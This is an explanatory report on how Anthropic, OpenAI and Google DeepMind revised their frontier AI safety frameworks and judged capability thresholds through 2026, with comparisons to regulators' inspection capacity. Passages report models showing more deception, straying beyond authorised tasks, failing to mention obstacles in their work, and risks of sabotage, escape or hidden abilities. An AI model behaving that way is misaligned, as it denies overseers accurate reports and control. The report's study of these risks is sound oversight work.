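In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. It promised to pause training if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, or after three months of other improvements. The tests had to leave a safety margin equal to a further sixfold increase in effective compute.

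In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had broken some of these rules. It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and the tests in one area weren't designed to show the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. At the same time, it released version 2.0 of the policy, which extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

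Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six after overrunning the shorter one by three days. It explained that the short interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well. That is plausible, but the extension was much longer than the overrun. A later version of the policy illustrates normal progress with a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute. At that pace, effective compute grows about 1.7-fold in three months and threefold in six, so the new interval allowed considerably more change between tests. An outsider can also check a deadline or a numerical margin more easily than an informal estimate.

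Version 2.0 also tightened some limits and loosened others. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research, and began requiring a positive case that a model is far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance. But a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the two texts, adds that the old version aimed for "containment", which includes stopping a model from escaping, while the new one covered only security against theft.

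In March 2025, with version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level designed for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard covered. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

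Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. But an insider who stole a model and published it would also give large numbers of people unguarded access, so the argument depends on such a theft being very unlikely.

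### The 2026 rewrite

The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which has no such commitment. Williams and Freund compared the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

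Anthropic now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The old policy had promised that more capable models would have security strong enough to stop a state from stealing them, but this is now only an industry recommendation. Anthropic withdrew promises about future protections, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any already in place.

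Anthropic also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Version 3.0 kept only the next threshold up, for models that compress two years of AI progress into one. However, Anthropic had started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models before the change, and it continues to cover that risk.

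Anthropic removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from its policy without explanation. It had never set a formal threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic also added a category for models that could sabotage the development of their successors.

In place of the lost commitments, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must state how much risk remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The reports also cover some models that only employees use. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public but not binding. One goal was to find more ways around its weapons safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses. Anthropic, which set the goal and judged the result itself, says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it achieved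 this on 6 October, almost three months early.

### What counts as doubling the pace of AI research

The surviving AI-research threshold has changed twice since February. "Compressing two years of progress into one" could mean that AI doubles researchers' productivity or that it doubles the pace at which models improve. In April, Anthropic chose the second meaning, which makes the threshold much harder to reach, though it called the change a clarification.

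Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example. Suppose that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows by

3 × 3 = 9 times.

Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives

9 × 9 = 81 times.

If computing power still triples in a year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in that year instead of three times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as normal. Doubling the research staff's productivity would probably fall well short of that, because experiments also need computing power.

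In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at the old rate and the company would not have crossed its threshold. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. But if the shortage ended, the pace could double at once, before the company had begun the precautions tied to the threshold. The current wording partly guards against this by letting Anthropic act on acceleration that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

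The novel-weapons threshold is harder to classify. In version 2.1, Anthropic asked whether a model could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Since May 2026, it has asked whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Replacing a specialist is a higher bar than improving a programme, but a private team with a few million dollars is a much more common danger than a state. Anthropic disclosed both threshold changes near the beginning of its August *Risk Report* (2026).

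### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) argued that its earlier plan had relied on thresholds being clear. Once a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to do the same. In practice, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not confidently call them safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

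Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards for later thresholds looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which wrote that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promises by defining the later safeguards weakly, but it said this would undermine the policy's purpose.

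Anthropic's main argument was about collective action. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do research on leading models. The company concedes that this had not yet happened.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and the old policy would then have required a pause or a drastic slowdown. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards would be ready. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but German banks faced a similar incentive and their estimates did tend to favour them.

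Developers can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when crossing it requires less of them. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it had met the AI-research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. That fits Karnofsky's prediction, although nobody can know what the company would have announced under the old rules. The admission also has smaller consequences. Anthropic now has to keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, test its models' alignment, pursue ambitious security research and publish the results with outside review, but it doesn't have to stop development. It recommends a far more demanding standard for the industry at this threshold, which is a strong argument that neither a major state nor a malicious employee could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

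Karnofsky credits the old policy with Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology questions, which needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He says an ambitious but achievable goal makes a company work harder, while an impossible one distorts its judgement. He gives this as a reason for the Roadmap's milder targets, but says it is an open question whether they will motivate staff as strongly.

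### The charge of broken promises

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* of abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, in a comment reproduced in the essay's LessWrong discussion.

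Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had reserved an exception for itself if competitors ignored similar limits. He regrets that people saw the policy as a way for the company to bind itself, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The texts support the critics more strongly for the first year than for later ones. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Ordinary competition didn't qualify. In October 2024, a footnote in version 2.0 broadened the exception to cover a competitor that had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anyone who had relied on the pause commitment since 2023 therefore lost a nearly unconditional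 promise, but people who first read the policy in version 2.0 could have known about the exception.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. They considered whether Anthropic should pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the exception later, or drop the promise openly and add new measures. They thought the second option would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding, and they preferred the third. They particularly valued the Risk Reports because models can be dangerous inside a company before release.

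They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public in a way that a report concluding that risk is high will not. Anthropic also continues to set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. They added that if collective action is the real problem, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

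Their preference for honesty depends on a prediction that Anthropic would never have paused alone. Karnofsky doesn't believe that a voluntary policy will lead any frontier company to slow development significantly. If he is right, the old commitment offered little protection in the situation for which Anthropic wrote it, and removing it did less harm than critics feared. But the case for developer-set thresholds would also be weaker, because it depends on developers holding back models that cross their thresholds. Karnofsky agrees that governments "can't leave this up to the companies".

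Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as version 3.1 states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he also says the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. No written threshold specifies what would lead the company to that conclusion. Amodei now wants legislation to slow the most advanced work.

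### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it rated high or lower.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two capability levels, high and critical. OpenAI may release a model with high capability once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The trial version barred the release of models rated high, but that rating took safeguards into account, so a capable model with strong filters could have rated medium and been released. The new rule is therefore a smaller retreat than it appears. The more important change is that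 OpenAI no longer has to score the model a second time, on the same scale, with its safeguards in place. Instead, its leaders judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI also narrowed the range of risks it tracks. It moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other measures, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for research, with no separate threshold. In 2026 the company published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

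The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It described possible safeguards but did not match them to levels. The second version, in February 2025, recommended a security level for each critical capability level and began to address models that deceive their developers. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research.

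Google tightened its framework again in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported in September that Google had raised its security standard for three types of capability. It had also added tracked levels below its critical ones for weapons and misalignment, to give warning before a model becomes critically dangerous. Google used the new system the next month. The weapons section of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, assesses tracked and critical levels separately.

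Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with frameworks similar to Anthropic's and worried that some would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own. Google's changes strengthened its framework. OpenAI wrote its own exception for competitors ten months before version 3.0, so it can't have copied Anthropic's change.

A company's best-known framework may not be the one that the law enforces. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers its statutory duties in other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. Under California's law, a penalty for breaking a framework would probably depend on that compliance document, so a company could put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, where breaking them carries less legal risk.

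### How one developer's weakness lowers another's limit

OpenAI's competitor clause lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

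These clauses are based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Suppose that companies A, B and C sell equally capable models, each with a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests. C then weakens its filter until it misses 50%. A reasons that attackers will use C's model anyway, so it lets its own filter miss 40%, and B does the same. The table shows the chance that an attacker who tries all three models gets an answer.

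| Share missed by A, B and C | If the filters miss the same requests | If they miss different requests independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 3% |
| 1%, 1%, 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 40%, 1%, 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 40%, 40%, 50% | 50% | 82% |

If the filters all miss the same requests, A is correct that its change adds no risk, but the change has made C's weakness harder to reverse. Before A and B relaxed their filters, C could have cut the risk from 50% to 1% by repairing its own, whereas the same repair would now cut it only to 40%. Each company can now truthfully say that its own filter makes little difference, while the total risk is 40 or 50 times what it was.

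If the filters miss different requests, A's reasoning is wrong, because an attacker whom C refuses may succeed with A. Before claiming its marginal risk is zero, A would need to know how much its competitor's failures overlap with its own. OpenAI's requirement to stay stronger than the competitor doesn't prevent this problem, because A and B still meet it in the last row, where the risk is highest.

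Meta went further in its 2025 framework by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under this test, even a very dangerous model would not meet the threshold if a competitor's model already enabled the same attack.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if competitors did less, but now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to raise them in certain conditions. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model able to dramatically accelerate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument.

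The second condition is hard to meet because it fails if even one competitor is careless. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of providing convincing evidence, all five would do so only about 33% of the time. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any single competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so.

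A fixed baseline can keep competitors' releases from moving a developer's risk threshold. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold compares a model's help with what a team could do if the best AI models were those of 2023. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A competitor's lax release in 2026 therefore can't change whether another developer's model has crossed either threshold, although it can still affect what that developer does next.

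Anthropic has added some procedural checks for decisions to proceed that rely on marginal risk. It must acknowledge significant absolute risk in its Risk Report even when its own marginal contribution is small. If it judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, it must publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. When marginal risk is a major part of the argument for proceeding, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power to appoint directors, must approve the report. Relying on marginal risk does not by itself require an outside review.

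## How AI developers have judged whether a threshold was crossed

A company can loosen a threshold without rewriting it, as the operators at Texas City did when they routinely overfilled their tower. An AI developer can do this unintentionally, because test results seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer has to decide what to do when it is unsure. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Two developers with identical published thresholds could then make different decisions. One that adds safeguards only when tests demonstrate the capability will release the model as usual, while one that adds them unless tests rule the capability out will hold the model back. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each leaned towards the first approach in some decisions and the second in others.

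### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

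OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, since a model that hacks well but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to cause harm on its own than one that can work unsupervised for days. But it also made the safeguards much harder to trigger. The Midas Project read a high cyber rating as enough, while OpenAI's reading also required a finding of long-range autonomy, which the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. If a developer can't measure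 a condition well and treats "not demonstrated" as "absent", it may never find that its models meet the condition, however capable they become.

The Midas Project thought the evidence suggested the opposite, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous. California lets a developer change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change, so OpenAI could have added the condition openly before the release. Instead, it explained the condition in a report on the model that benefited from it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and revise it.

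The release went ahead. California's attorney general could seek penalties if OpenAI broke its framework, but the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February, the day Nolan's article appeared, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level-researcher threshold, which the company removed from its policy two weeks later. Anthropic also said that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

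Opus 4.6 had become too good for the tests to measure precisely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It does this by testing the model on some tasks it can do and others it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Understanding AI pointed out.

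Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were in the same state, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Even if all 16 had said that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, and they were a random sample, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have disagreed. METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative.

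METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported, since the release, that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's judgement was therefore probably right but poorly supported at the time, and some of the better evidence became available only because people were already using the model. Waiting for such evidence would be unacceptable with a model that might do catastrophic harm in the first weeks after its release.

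Although Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk and gave METR (2026) an unredacted version to review. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case about much the same danger, so the determination mattered less.

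### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

METR had also objected that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully. Anthropic's remaining AI-research threshold covers that possibility. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet the threshold without such a model if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

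In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2, and it still rated the risk from automated research as low. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found that the company was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between its strongest models.

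METR read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

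METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and adds that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of whether progress at Anthropic had sped up. It was based on interviews with about 15 employees and 11 weeks of access to internal data. The estimates below come from both studies and from Anthropic's own report.

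| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 times |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, October | 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same analysis under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
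| Judgement of most of METR's team, October | About 2 times |

If the interval around 1.9 is a 95% interval, there was very roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. A company that waits for proof of a crossing would say that it had not crossed the threshold, while one that wants to rule out a crossing would have to say that it might have. METR's team said a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them either. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, draws attention to the estimate that includes other companies' models, which is well below the threshold.

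The result also depends on the baseline. A gain of 30 benchmark points a year is twice a baseline of 15 but only 1.5 times a baseline of 20. METR compared progress since October 2025 with the previous 19 months, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI. That baseline could be higher, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

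How much of an acceleration AI caused is also a matter of judgement. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. One Anthropic researcher instead said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old one. That would be enough under Anthropic's wording, which doesn't require AI to cause all of the doubling. If the wording did require that, the same data would have led to the opposite determination.

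Employees said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't contradict a doubling of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explained why in a personal essay. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace, close to the threefold improvement in Anthropic's own example. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to that improvement, then

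algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments),

so making algorithms improve *s* times as fast takes *s*² times as much labour, or four to nine times as much. Ideas also become harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Outsiders had little chance of reaching a firm view on their own. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's safety reports first put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times and then at about 1.7. It adds that METR's figure rose to 1.9 when newer unreleased models were included. Someone who saw only the released models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted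 most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. METR's review came from a separate arrangement with the company.

### The determination in the share offering

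While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic changed its account of the threshold in successive filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's studies appeared, it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

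The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it stated with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the safety report concerns a single model and the determination concerns the company's future research. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

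Relying on expectations is the more cautious approach. A benchmark shows faster progress only after researchers have done the work, so a company that waits for a clear trend will take precautions late. But the filing left out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material it had kept METR from publishing.

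The incentives here were also unlike those of the German banks, which saved capital by reporting less risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the October filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Meeting the threshold was therefore both a safety warning and a sign that the plan was working. Anthropic was selling about 801 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would raise about $56 billion to $63 billion before costs. None of this shows that Anthropic exaggerated. A company selling shares has a legal duty to tell investors about important risks, and leaving out a threshold it expected to cross would have been dangerous. But its willingness to admit crossing this threshold is little evidence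 of how it would treat one that blocked a profitable release.

### Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "critical" cyber capability. The company made this determination, its most cautious of the year, on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day. Preliminary tests had shown large advances over the previous few days. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

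OpenAI withheld safeguards in February because GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated autonomy, but in August it added safeguards because tests had not excluded a capability. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

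This is the clearest case in 2026 of a written threshold changing what a developer did. OpenAI acted within days of the test results and before any release, and it cited a definition it had already published. But work that met the new requirements could continue during the pause, and OpenAI didn't disclose how much work had stopped. It also didn't name a test result that would settle whether Astra was critical, so outsiders couldn't predict when the company would consider a release acceptable.

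Despite the finding, OpenAI released another Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

### The shelved model and the delayed training run

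OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, between those two models, but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a finished flagship model is expensive and is strong evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release.

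The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence for published thresholds, because OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do and the reported problem was how this model behaved. The framework's safeguards against deception and sabotage, which are also at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, might have applied. But Jain referred to company standards, and outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of them or by how much GPT-6.2 Astra passed.

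In Anthropic's announcement on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that it had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These steps went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the share-offering document that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

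Anthropic's determination that it had met its acceleration threshold may well have influenced the decision to delay. The delay came 20 days after the company told investors about the determination, and the policy's plans for that threshold also concern security and alignment. But those plans don't require Anthropic to delay training or stop releases, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may also have little practical effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

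Because Anthropic's acceleration threshold didn't require the delay, the company could end it early without breaking that part of its policy. The next time Anthropic meets such a threshold, it could also train on schedule and still comply.

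## Can regulators check what firms write?

Outsiders could assess how close Anthropic was to its acceleration threshold only because the company let METR examine private data. To check a developer's determination, a regulator needs similar access, staff who can interpret the data, and authority to act on what they find. Chemical and food regulators have often lacked at least one of these, while European bank supervisors have come closest to having all three.

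### What a reviewer has to judge

An inspector can sometimes enforce a fixed rule with an instrument. If the law requires a plant to hold roast beef at 145°F for four minutes, a thermometer and a clock are enough. Someone reviewing a firm's own plan, however, has to decide whether the plan covers every serious hazard, whether its limits are defensible, and whether staff follow it.

Suppose a developer's framework sets a limit at expert-level help with a biological weapon. If the framework leaves out some other danger, only a reader who already knows about that danger will notice. To judge the limit, regulators need an idea of how much expert-level help would improve an attacker's chances. To judge whether the developer follows the framework, they need the test logs, the software that staff connected to the model, and a record of how managers reached their conclusion. This work requires a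 biologist, an engineer who builds model tests, and an auditor.

The Transportation Research Board studied pipeline and offshore oil regulation in North America and the North Sea. It warned that both firms and regulators may need new skills before management-based rules, which have firms write their own plans, can work. It also warned that regulators may find it hard to monitor firms and keep them motivated to improve. Rules that specify equipment may be easier to enforce, and regulators in all four case studies used some of them alongside firm-written plans.

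Reviewing a plan also takes time. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in August 2012, the Chemical Safety Board found that state inspectors had made three planned inspections there since 2006, spending an average of about 50 hours on each and issuing no fines. Federal OSHA inspections of refineries elsewhere, under a programme that followed the Texas City explosion, took roughly 1,000 hours each and found an average of about 11 violations. The refineries differed, so the extra hours may not explain the whole difference in results, but inspectors have little time in 50 hours to compare a refinery's records with its pipes.

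### Inspectors in chemical and food plants

OSHA and its state partners have about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces, and only some of the inspectors are trained in process safety. In the decade before Texas City, OSHA carried out nine process-safety inspections of its most thorough kind in the industries it had targeted, none of them at a refinery.

California had seven process-safety inspectors for more than 1,600 plants at the time of the Richmond fire. If each worked 1,800 hours a year and every inspection took 1,000 hours, they would have reached each plant about once in 127 years. At 50 hours per inspection, they could have visited each plant about every six years, but would have seen much less. Most plants are simpler than a refinery, so the actual trade-off between thorough and frequent inspections was less severe, and California has since enlarged the inspection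 unit.

The Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents in far more depth than an ordinary inspection allows, but it cannot fine companies or order changes. In 2025, when the White House proposed closing it, it had only a few dozen staff and a budget of about $14 million.

Meat plants get much closer attention. FSIS has had more than 7,000 front-line staff in recent years for roughly 6,800 plants. An inspector must be present throughout slaughter and must visit each processing plant at least once per shift. Inspectors visited the Boar's Head plant often enough to record one violation after another, but officials did not act on those records in time, and the plant kept operating.

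### The European Central Bank's model review

Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations of internal models at 65 large banks. The ECB's supervisory arm had more than 1,000 staff and added national experts and outside consultants to the teams. The teams examined the data behind the banks' estimates, how the banks had built their models, and whether both met the rules.

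The teams recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings, about 29 per investigation, and classed roughly 30% as serious. Supervisors had missed a great deal when they first approved these models. The ECB estimated that the review raised the risk-weighted assets under the models by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the basic 8% requirement, that means about €22 billion more capital.

The ECB had several advantages over an AI regulator. It could go into a bank and take data on individual loans, then compare old forecasts with actual defaults. It had a detailed common rulebook for judging the models, and it could impose a safety margin or stop a bank from using a model. Banks also paid for their supervision through fees, so the ECB didn't depend on a legislature's yearly budget.

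Even so, the ECB's review took five years. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, so an AI regulator working at that pace would often finish reviewing a framework after the developer had replaced it.

### Who reads the frameworks

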